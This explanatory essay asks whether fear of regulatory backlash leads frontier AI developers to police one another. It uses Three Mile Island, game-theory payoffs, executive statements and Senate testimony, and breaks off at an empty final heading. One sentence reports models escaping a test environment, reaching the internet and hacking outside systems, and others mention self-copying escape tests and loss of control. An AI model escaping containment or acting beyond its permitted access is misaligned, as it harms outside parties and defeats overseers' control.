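# Fear of industry-wide regulatory backlash as a shared stake for AI developers

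## The claim and the accident it draws on

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people in and around the industry argue that if one of these companies caused a disaster, governments would heavily restrict all of them. If they are right, each company has a selfish reason to care how safely its rivals work. People who make this argument usually cite the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. It did little physical harm outside the plant, but many people blame it for the end of new reactor orders in the United States. That explanation is disputed because utilities had begun cancelling planned reactors years earlier.

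### What happened at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators of the station's second reactor. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. But a reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down and needs cooling for a long time. Pressure rose in the cooling system, and a relief valve opened to release it but then stuck open. A lamp on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving electric power. When the lamp went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

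At Three Mile Island, cooling water escaped as steam for roughly two hours. *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, explains why nobody noticed. The plant had no instrument to measure the water level over the core, so the operators judged it from the level in a connected tank. That level was rising, so they feared there was too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated, and about half the fuel melted.

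The accident released very little radiation. The NRC estimates that the 2 million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable effects on health. A few researchers have since found more cancers near the plant, but they have not established that the accident caused them.

The alarm was out of proportion to the radiation dose. The utility first told the state that everything was under control, and then the utility and state officials contradicted each other about whether radiation had escaped. Officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor vessel might explode. The governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave, and within days about 140,000 people had evacuated.

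President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, which reported that October. It criticised the utility, the NRC and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and noted that valves of this type had failed 11 times before, nine of them in the open position. Eighteen months before the accident, a malfunction at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse, had begun the same way. That reactor was running at low power, and its operators caught the fault in 20 minutes. The manufacturer's engineers recognised the problem, but the company never clearly warned its other customers. A clear warning would have helped every utility with such a reactor, and also utilities without one.

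The NRC then tightened its rules for the whole industry, raising its requirements for plant design and operator training. It also expanded a programme that now keeps at least two inspectors at every plant. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's reactors.

### From reactors to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The works address four problems: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these categories is about how AI firms affect one another. Much of the literature concerns weapons and treaties, and nuclear power appears mainly in the newer papers on domestic safety regulation. Those papers draw on the NRC, nuclear liability law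 and incident reporting for arrangements that an AI regulator might adapt.

Critics of the analogy note that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that it changes quickly, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments led the early development of nuclear technology. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even if the match is not close, for instance as a warning about what will not work. Some of the reviewed authors also caution that no one can observe how history would otherwise have gone and that one case supports only a weak lesson, which matters here because the United States has had only one accident like Three Mile Island.

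People who cite the accident also do not always draw the same lesson from it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show how an organisation drifts towards failure. The plant's staff had grown used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, and each one that passed without harm made the next seem normal. The argument about rival developers depends instead on what happened after the accident.

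*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that a single large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall the technology, as happened with nuclear power. More than half of Americans favoured expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. CNAS addressed its warning to the government. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability and insurance for AI developers, extends the warning to the companies. It argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, so developers need some way of policing each other.

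Put together, the claim is a chain of five links:

1. Disaster: one developer causes serious harm.
2. Reaction: the public and politicians turn against the technology.
3. Restriction: the reaction becomes binding rules, and does not fade after some hearings and headlines.
4. Spread: the rules fall on every developer, including those that took care.
5. Pressure: developers foresee all this and press one another to take care.

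Regulatory backlash means new legal or official limits on a technology that come about because an accident or scandal has turned people against it. If the limits spread, developers have a shared stake, meaning a loss that every firm in the industry would bear because of one firm's failure. Peer pressure is anything one developer does to make another work more safely, such as public criticism, inspection, exclusion or a report to a regulator. Self-regulation means that firms set rules for one another and enforce them, with or without the backing of a government regulator.

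An incident short of a full disaster may be enough to start the chain. People in AI policy use the term "warning shot" for an incident serious enough to alarm people but not so large that it is too late to respond. Three Mile Island was one for nuclear power. CNAS has applied the term to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models escaped an isolated test environment, got onto the internet and hacked into outside systems.

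### How the chain can break at the end

Even if a disaster really would bring binding rules that burden every developer, developers would not necessarily press one another to be careful.

Some invented figures show why. Six developers would each lose $10 billion in a backlash, and one of them could take a precaution that costs $200 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. If we count only losses from the backlash, the precaution is worth $100 million to the company that pays for it and $600 million to the six together. All six would like the precaution taken, but the company that has to pay for it would rather not. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all took care, but each gains by leaving the care to others. Free-riding means benefiting from others' care without paying for one's own.

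The other five developers could insist on the precaution, but each may wait for another to begin, because whichever one presses a rival bears the burdens alone and shares the benefit with everyone. It spends staff time and goodwill, may invite scrutiny of its own work, and has to mind antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. A cheap enough form of pressure or a large enough threat can still get the precaution taken. If pressing a rival cost $50 million, any of the five would gain by doing it alone, and if the backlash would cost each company $30 billion, the careless company would gain by paying for the precaution unasked.

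*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that Congress amended the nuclear liability law in 1975 to make all reactor operators contribute to the excess losses from a major accident at any plant. The law thus gave the utilities a shared financial stake, but they built no effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. One reason may be that the scheme collected money only after an accident, so operators felt no financial pressure beforehand. This is a single case, but it weakens the use of the utilities as proof that a shared stake produces peer pressure. The utilities acted on a backlash that was already under way, whereas the claim about AI requires developers to act on one they only expect.

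Free-riding is a calculated choice, but developers may also fail to take care without calculating. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also describes the unilateralist's curse: the more well-meaning actors there are, each deciding alone on imperfect knowledge, the more likely it is that one of them does something harmful by mistake. A founder who sincerely believes a new system is safe does not think they are risking the industry's future. The drift that Barkett and colleagues describe is similar, in that people inside a company can complete every safety procedure and believe in the result. Fear of a backlash does little to restrain someone who does not think they are about to cause one. Rivals might see the danger more clearly, but only if they can see what is happening inside the company.

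### The developers and their promises

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine leading developers in July 2026. Five are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three are Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek), and Mistral is European. Anthropic received the highest overall mark, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Every American utility with a reactor answered to the NRC in 1979, but these nine companies have no regulator in common. "Every developer" in the chain therefore has to mean every developer that the reacting government can regulate.

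Most of these companies' safety commitments are voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document describing how a developer will manage risks as its models grow more capable. As Barkett and colleagues point out, the companies write these frameworks, run the tests and decide how to act on the results. They can also rewrite the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do.

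Governments have mostly asked for more promises. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 30 September 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, based on independent audits and internal controls. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have since set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that several developers in Britain agreed in early December to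 the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development.

Binding exceptions include the European Union's rules and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California carries out that law to affect AI governance well beyond the state. Even so, much of the regulatory system that an American backlash against AI would rely on does not exist yet. In the 1979 backlash, the NRC already licensed every reactor and could tighten the conditions. AI developers therefore have more to lose from the creation of such a system, and politicians have more work to do to create it.

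### Three questions

Arguments about a regulatory backlash often fail to separate three questions: whether the threat is real, whether developers believe in it, and whether that belief changes what they do. The answer to one doesn't determine the others, because developers may overlook a real threat or fear an imaginary one enough to become careful.

Polls on nuclear power and the record of past legislation are evidence only about whether the threat is real. The most plentiful evidence of what developers believe is what their executives say, but much of it proves little because executives risk nothing by saying it. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI gave reassuring public messages that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation.

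Conduct is better evidence, but developers have other reasons to be careful, which must be separated from fear of a backlash. Customers dislike models that make things up, so a company that fixes this fault wins business, and competition alone will motivate a good deal of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this motive is much weaker for rare catastrophes, since preventing them brings no reliable market advantage. If fear of a backlash does affect developers, the effect should be easiest to see in their spending on those rare risks, and above all in what they do about the risks their rivals run, since their own customers give them little reason to think about those.

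## The case that fear of backlash makes developers police one another

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes the case most fully. Trout recommends insurance as the remedy and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, but the firm did not pay for the research.

Trout, like many experts, expects serious AI accidents to be rare, catastrophic and heavily publicised. The public is already pessimistic about the technology. Trout argues that the industry as a whole bears much of the risk from such accidents because its members share a reputation, and that most discussions overlook this. One reason they share a reputation is that outsiders can rarely tell a careful developer from a careless one, so they are likely to judge every company by the one in the news. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while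 they worked at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) compare AI with aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot judge for themselves.

Trout expects developers to take much less care than would be efficient, because each can free-ride on the care of the others. They would skip precautions that are worth more to society than they cost. Developers would be the first to lose from a disaster, and they would probably pass some of the loss on to customers. At worst, the industry would collapse into a new "AI winter", a period when the field loses funding and interest, and consumers might go without the benefits of AI for a generation.

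Trout presents INPO as the model for mutual policing and sees no reason for AI developers to wait for an accident of their own before doing the same. They might also share information that would prevent catastrophic mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several leading developers cooperate on safety, might grow into such a body, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go".

Trout argues, less strongly than the heading above, that developers have a reason to police one another, but doubts that it will be enough. Competitors would have to trust each other, make credible promises, and work together despite different worldviews. Trout treats these obstacles as symptoms of a market failure, which government should correct by making developers insure against catastrophes. The insurer would ideally be a mutual, a company that its customers own. Each developer could then vote on the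 mutual's board and so have a say in the standards its rivals must meet, and the law would shield their cooperation on safety from antitrust suits. Trout expects this could raise the developers' profits as well as public welfare.

The argument also depends on whether a government would respond to a disaster by restricting the industry or rescuing it. Trout notes that the more likely a backlash is, the less likely a bailout must be. A developer that expects a bailout has less to fear from a rival's mistake. American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as critical to the economy and national security.

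### What chief executives have said

Trout does not run a frontier developer, and neither do the CNAS analysts, who have stated the danger to the industry as plainly as anyone. Few chief executives have made the argument publicly under their own names. The closest reports concern private remarks, and each lacks part of the argument.

In March 2026 The Economist reported, in *Accelerate like hell*, that AI bosses privately worry about a "Chernobyl moment", a deadly or ruinous disaster in which their technology plays a part. The magazine named none of these bosses and did not mention any restrictions that might follow such a disaster. Tangermann's article for Futurism, *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, added that the executives feared AI would become "publicly toxic". That is closer to a fear of backlash, but it is Tangermann's interpretation and does not appear in The Economist's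 article.

Tangermann also quoted Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, who said that the Hindenburg disaster killed off the airship and that AI faces a similar risk. Wooldridge was talking about a worldwide loss of interest in a technology, which can ruin every company in an industry even if no new laws are passed.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says an unnamed chief executive privately told him the prospects were so grim that "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. NDTV reported his remarks in February 2026 in *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Russell retold the story in Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, adding that the executive did not expect governments to act without such a disaster. If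 his account is accurate, this executive believes a disaster would bring regulation and welcomes that regulation. The prospect of new rules gives someone with that view no reason to restrain a rival.

Executives publicly speak of the industry as having a shared reputation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had blamed some of the public's unease on the industry's failure to explain what AI will bring. "The industry has done a terrible job of this on the whole," Altman told Bloomberg Television. That unease came largely from data centres, electricity bills and the threat to jobs, which many companies had caused together over several years, rather than from one company's accident.

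Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written more than most about how developers affect one another, and in three essays from 2026 he justifies restraint by the harm that AI could do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June), he proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He proposed that the government could block a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September), he warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes the risks more acute and said that Anthropic had tried to get companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November), he argued that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the many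 developers able to build powerful AI.

Other executives gave similar reasons on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, when several called for limits within hours of each other. VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected the statements in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for shared limits on how far AI's intelligence may exceed that of humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in charge. Amodei's suggestions for Congress included independent audits, evaluators working inside the developers, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one.

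VandeHei and Allen took this to mean that the developers do not trust themselves or each other. Amodei doubted that every developer would restrain itself voluntarily. Two months after Anthropic and its rivals signed a voluntary commitment at the White House, he wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Executives who ask for regulation could also be afraid of it, since a company that expects a harsh law after a disaster may prefer a well-designed one beforehand. But the reason the executives gave was that AI might escape human control, a loss that developers would share even without new regulation. A developer that fears a rival's system will kill people has a reason to make the rival more careful even if no government would ever respond. The executives' statements therefore show that developers see one another's conduct as their business, but don't establish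 how much the fear of restrictions contributes.

Developers who say nothing about restrictions may still fear them, since an executive gains little by saying publicly that legislation would be one of the worst consequences of a disaster. Companies do warn about heavy regulation when they lobby, but lobbyists have reason to exaggerate the fear.

### Why each developer waits for the others

Russell told Noema that Amodei and Hassabis had both said in the same year that they wanted to stop, but only if everyone else agreed to stop too. He said a chief executive who stopped alone would lose the company's business and then their job, without improving anything. He regards such statements as a signal to governments to arrange an agreement or impose control.

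Askell and colleagues analysed this predicament in 2019. Responsible development, as they define it, includes testing a system's safety and security and being willing to delay or abandon it. This takes money and time, and delay is especially damaging if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage, for instance because customers find it hard to switch. One company may then cut its safety work to get ahead, and its rivals may cut theirs to keep up. The companies reach the market in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but with more dangerous products. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that later entrants often do better than pioneers, and they present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios.

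Speed is valuable in the pharmaceutical industry too, yet drug companies have not raced to the bottom on safety. The paper attributes this to regulation, liability and the market, which make a safety failure expensive for the company that causes it. It lists "burdensome regulation of the industry" among the consequences of releasing unsafe products. Unlike a lawsuit against the careless company, such regulation also burdens its competitors.

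Each developer would therefore like to be free to hurry and would like its rivals to be careful. To find out when a developer will take care anyway, Askell and colleagues use a simple game. Two companies each either "cooperate", by developing responsibly, or "defect". One company's results look like this:

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| The company cooperates | a | b |
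| The company defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's estimation, that its rival will cooperate. The company does best to cooperate if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

The left side is what it can expect from cooperating and the right side is what it can expect from defecting. The paper derives five factors that favour cooperation:

- High Trust: the company thinks its rival more likely to cooperate (a higher p).
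- Shared Upside: both gain more when both cooperate (a higher a).
- Low Exposure: a company loses less if it cooperates and its rival does not (a higher b).
- Low Advantage: a company gains less by defecting while its rival cooperates (a lower c).
- Shared Downside: both do worse when both defect (a lower d).

Anthropic insisted on legal safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Accelerate like hell* recounts that President Trump responded on 27 February 2026 by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and that OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon the same day. Altman said that OpenAI would also refuse those uses, and that its technical safeguards made further legal guarantees unnecessary. Even so, Anthropic risked losing government business by holding out for stricter terms, while a competitor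 gained some. The Economist concluded that "only the reckless will survive" if governments punish caution this severely.

Fear of a backlash belongs mainly under Shared Downside, since a backlash is most likely when everyone is careless. But one careless company can be enough to cause a backlash that also hurts the careful one. The threat therefore lowers b (the payoff to the careful company when the other is careless) and c (the payoff to that careless company) as well as d (the payoff when both are careless). The fall in c and d encourages care, but the fall in b discourages it, because a company that pays for safety work and still suffers the backlash gets less for its money. Whether the fear makes a developer careful depends on whether the first effect outweighs the second.

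### A worked example

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to do some safety work or skip it. The figures are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars. Skipping saves a developer 10 but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a backlash that would cost each developer 300. Since 2 per cent of 300 is 6, each skip costs the developer that skips an expected 6 and its rival another 6. The table gives the first developer's result and then the second's, compared with both doing the work.

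| | Second takes care | Second skips |
|---|---|---|
| First takes care | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| First skips | 4, −6 | −2, −2 |

If the second developer takes care, the first gets 4 by skipping and 0 by taking care. If the second skips, the first gets −2 by skipping too and −6 by taking care. Skipping is better by 4 in both cases. The second developer faces the same choice, so both skip and get −2 each, although each would have gotten 0 if both had taken care.

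Fear of a backlash reduces the advantage of skipping from 10 to 4, because each developer expects to lose 6 from its own skip. It also stands to lose 6 if its rival skips, but it cannot avoid that loss by being careful itself, so the loss doesn't affect its choice. More trust would not help either, because skipping is better by 4 however likely the rival is to take care.

Now suppose a developer's peers also impose a penalty of 5 if it skips, perhaps by excluding it from joint research or warning its customers. If the rival takes care, skipping now brings −1, while taking care brings 0. If the rival skips, skipping brings −7, while taking care brings −6. Both developers therefore take care, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 4 would have the same effect, provided each developer is sure it would be penalized for skipping.

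If two developers are both skipping care, each would gain 2 if both took care, so neither would spend more than 2 on a system that binds them equally. Each would gain 6 if only its rival took care, so a developer may sincerely want its rivals inspected and still resist inspection itself. A common system is more attractive when there are more developers. If six developers all skip care, each saves 10 and loses 36, so a system that made all six take care would be worth 26 to each of them. However, six developers also have more opportunity to leave enforcement to someone else.

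Developers who face the same choice repeatedly may not need a separate penalty. Askell and colleagues point out that repetition generally makes cooperation easier, because companies can earn trust and fear retaliation. Suppose each of the two developers will take care until the other skips, and will then skip in every later round. A developer that skips first gains 4 at once but loses 2 in each later round, so taking care is the better choice if the developer values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. Such retaliation would make a disaster more likely, though, and companies that expect AI to advance very rapidly may think only the next round matters.

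Both the penalty and the retaliation require developers to know when a rival has skipped safety work. The paper lists this among its model's simplifications, since real companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. They can also do more or less safety work instead of all or none, and may fall short without intending to. The model treats companies as if they cared only about profit. The paper rejects that view of companies and cautions that treating them this way can help make it true.

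The argument for policing applies when a backlash would cost each of the two developers between 250 and 500. Above 500, the expected loss from a developer's own skip exceeds the 10 that it saves, so each developer takes care for its own sake. If the backlash would cost each of them 600, for example, each skip costs both of them an expected 12. A developer that skips then gets −2 instead of 0 if its rival takes care, and −14 instead of −12 if its rival skips. Below 250, the two developers are better off when both skip, so the fear gives them no common interest in taking care. With six developers, the lower limit drops to about 83 because each of them is exposed to six skips.

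Fear of backlash alone makes a developer careful only when its own share of the expected loss is greater than what it saves by skipping precautions. When its share is smaller than that saving but the expected loss to the whole industry is larger, the developer has a reason to police its rivals but still has an incentive to skip precautions itself.

Even a very costly backlash may not restrain every developer. A company cannot lose more than it has, so a start-up worth 400 would count a backlash of 600 as a loss of only 400. Adding two percentage points to the risk would then cost it an expected 8, less than the 10 it saves by skipping. A developer may also misjudge the danger. If it thinks that skipping adds one percentage point to the risk instead of two, it expects to lose only 6 and skips. Trout considers this error likely, because the company willing to build the most powerful systems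 fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. A rival with a better estimate would expect to lose 12 from that company's skip, and would have good reason to pay to stop it.

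## The case that the fear is mainly rhetoric

A warning about regulatory backlash may be what economists call cheap talk, a statement that someone can make without giving anything up and that is therefore little evidence of what the speaker believes. A chief executive who predicts that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on every company commits to nothing. The prediction concerns the aftermath of an accident that has not happened, so nobody can show that it is wrong. An executive can also use it to support almost any request to a government.

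### When talk is evidence

Suppose a listener thinks a company is as likely to fear a backlash as not. If nine in ten companies of either kind would issue a warning, hearing one should not change the listener's estimate. Now suppose the company helps to pay for inspections of its rivals' safety work. If six in ten fearful companies would do this but only one in ten of the others, the listener should put the chance that the company is afraid at about 86 per cent (0.6 divided by 0.6 + 0.1). The payment is evidence of fear because the expense deters most companies that are not afraid. An expensive advertising campaign would not be evidence of fear if both kinds of company profited from it equally.

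Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same outcome. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can believe each other about which way they will turn, since neither gains by lying. Developers and governments agree that disasters are bad, but they disagree about who should pay to prevent them, so a government has reason to doubt what a developer tells it.

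Some warnings do hurt the speaker's own company. In March 2026 Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* pointed out that describing AI as dangerous can help a company raise money, because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, but that it also puts off consumers. Only 26 per cent of voters viewed AI positively in an NBC News poll. A warning about backlash is less risky for the speaker than a warning about extinction, because the speaker can blame a careless rival or an excitable public and need not call their own product dangerous.

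Several chief executives told Axios privately that they feared an anti-AI wave strong enough to power a "ban AI" movement heading into 2028. Anonymous remarks bring the speaker no publicity, so they are better evidence of belief than speeches. But the executives were worried about AI's general unpopularity and were struggling to find a more uplifting message. A company can sincerely fear a backlash and respond with better publicity instead of more safety work.

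### Three uses of the same fear

In *The case for targeted regulation*, published on 31 October 2024, Anthropic used the fear of a backlash to argue for early rules. It urged governments to act within eighteen months and warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that would hamper progress without preventing harm. Anthropic wanted the law to make developers publish their safety policies and risk test results, with some way of checking both. It also worried that clumsy rules would discredit necessary ones.

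Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had used nuclear history to argue for light regulation of AI. In a March 2024 conversation, which the firm published as *America Needs More Techno-Optimism*, he recalled President Nixon's plan for 1,000 new nuclear power stations and said that the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "guarantees that won't happen". He blamed much of America's slower technological progress since the 1960s on regulation. He argued that governments should regulate particular uses of AI, and mostly have laws for that already, but should not regulate the technology itself.

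The NRC took over reactor licensing in 1975, four years before Three Mile Island. In Andreessen's account, then, regulation could stifle the industry without an accident. A developer that accepts this account has reason to resist regulators but no particular reason to watch its rivals.

Anthropic rejected both Andreessen's conclusion and his remedy, arguing that regulating AI by use makes little sense for a general model, which can serve almost any purpose, including a catastrophic one. The CNAS analysts, whose article on a "Chernobyl moment" appeared in Just Security in early 2025, took a position between the two. They wanted "smart, lightweight oversight", with government testing of the most advanced models and a central system for reporting incidents. Officials who understood the technology could then respond to an accident with targeted safeguards instead of blanket restrictions.

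Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argues that executives should say less about danger. In January 2026, he called gloomy talk unhelpful to the industry and to governments, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*. The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026) reported that when an interviewer asked him in late April about polls and a growing stigma around AI, he blamed chief executives who think they know everything, and complained especially about their predictions of mass unemployment.

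Huang connected such talk with regulation more directly in July, when he urged policymakers not to act on "science fiction" and agreed that the administration might overcorrect (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). In *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*, Boak (2026) reported in June that Huang accepted a need for some regulation and safety standards, but wanted officials to specify a risk before imposing export controls.

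These proposals conflict. Anthropic would make companies publish evidence of danger, but Huang wants them to stop alarming people. Anthropic also considers the underlying models the right thing to regulate, whereas Andreessen would leave them alone. We therefore can't predict much about what someone will do from their fear of heavy regulation.

Each proposal also suits its proposer's business. Anthropic already had a safety policy of the kind it wanted the law to require, Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Nvidia had lobbied for more than a year to sell more chips to China. We would expect this if the fear were only a convenient argument. But people can share a fear and sincerely disagree about the remedy, and they often choose their work because of what they already believe.

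### What Altman asked of the Senate

Altman's testimony to the US Senate in 2023 and 2025 allows a comparison of what he wanted under two governments. At the first hearing, on 16 May 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and asked whether AI tools should need licences too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. An IBM witness told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, so a company could reject the idea even at that hearing.

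Senator John Kennedy then asked the witnesses to assume that Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it in a way that hurt the technology. He asked what rules they would make themselves. Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. When Graham asked why he was so willing to have an agency, Altman cited the technology's downsides and did not mention a backlash.

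When Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, and he replied, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Cruz's wording invited that answer, but the licensing scheme Altman had proposed in 2023 was also a form of prior approval. Altman told the next senator that self-regulation was not enough and that "some policy is good", though he added that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

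In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman did not ask for licences. He wrote mainly about infrastructure and American leadership, though he also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had to be safe. By AGI he meant, roughly, a system that can tackle complex problems in many fields at a human level. In 2023 he had said that licences would be needed as developers approached AGI, which might take a long time, and not for the models of the day. In 2025 he was confident that AGI would arrive during President Trump's term. By his earlier reasoning, licences had become more urgent.

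The public showed little sign of having become less likely to turn against AI in those two years. The CNAS analysts noted in early 2025 that most Americans were more concerned than excited about it. But the politics had clearly changed. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) pointed out that a different party was in power, and Fortune (2025) described mostly friendly and deferential lawmakers at a hearing about beating China. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

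Altman explained that he had learned "more about how the world works". He complained that European rules delayed OpenAI's new features and models there, which is a reason to fear regulation but has nothing to do with accidents.

The threat also depends on who is in office, because a backlash produces rules only if politicians write them. Altman might reasonably have judged that the new administration would not restrict AI even after an accident. But a company that feared a backlash under the next administration would still have had reason to want a moderate law in place first.

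Boak reported that by June 2026 the Trump administration had moved towards stricter oversight. In September, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". His tone had again changed with the government's. But Astra was also the first model that OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability, so growing danger could explain the change just as well. Since the review was voluntary, he could welcome it without endorsing the prior approval he had rejected in 2025.

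### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. He said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to protect themselves, usually from competitors. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

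In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, explained how such a strategy might work. Only rich companies could afford independent tests and the staff to handle complex rules. If the government could also block models that failed the tests, it might remove open models, which anyone can download and run. Businesses that relied on them would then have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Miller compared this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic medicines never reach the market.

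If this account is right, Anthropic expects to gain from regulation and has no need to fear it. That would undermine the idea of a shared stake, at least for rules Anthropic helped to write. Anthropic could still fear rules that an angry legislature passed after a disaster.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it an "outrageous lie" to say that he wanted to control the industry because he thought only he could build AI safely (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). The company said that he had advocated a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic. Anthropic had also been positive overall about SB 1047, an unsuccessful California bill on the safety of the most powerful models.

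A company that asks for rules that bind itself may still be seeking capture, because a rule that binds everyone can hurt small firms most. Which companies the rule would cover matters more. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments could easily identify the relevant developers, because building a base model takes resources such as hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. A ten-person start-up does not train such models and would not have to pay for testing them. But it might lose a free model that it relied on, so Miller's objection still has some force.

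A self-serving claim can also be true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits when people worry about fires, but the risk of fire is real. The critics have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that heavier rules might slow. These motives are reasons to examine everyone's claims closely, but they are not enough to determine who is right.

Anthropic's position also angered the White House. Clark tried to limit the damage, calling the attack "perplexing" and saying that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's willingness to annoy a powerful government is some evidence that it wanted the rules it asked for, but does not show whether it wanted them to prevent harm, to forestall a backlash or to hold back competitors.

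### The charge of marketing

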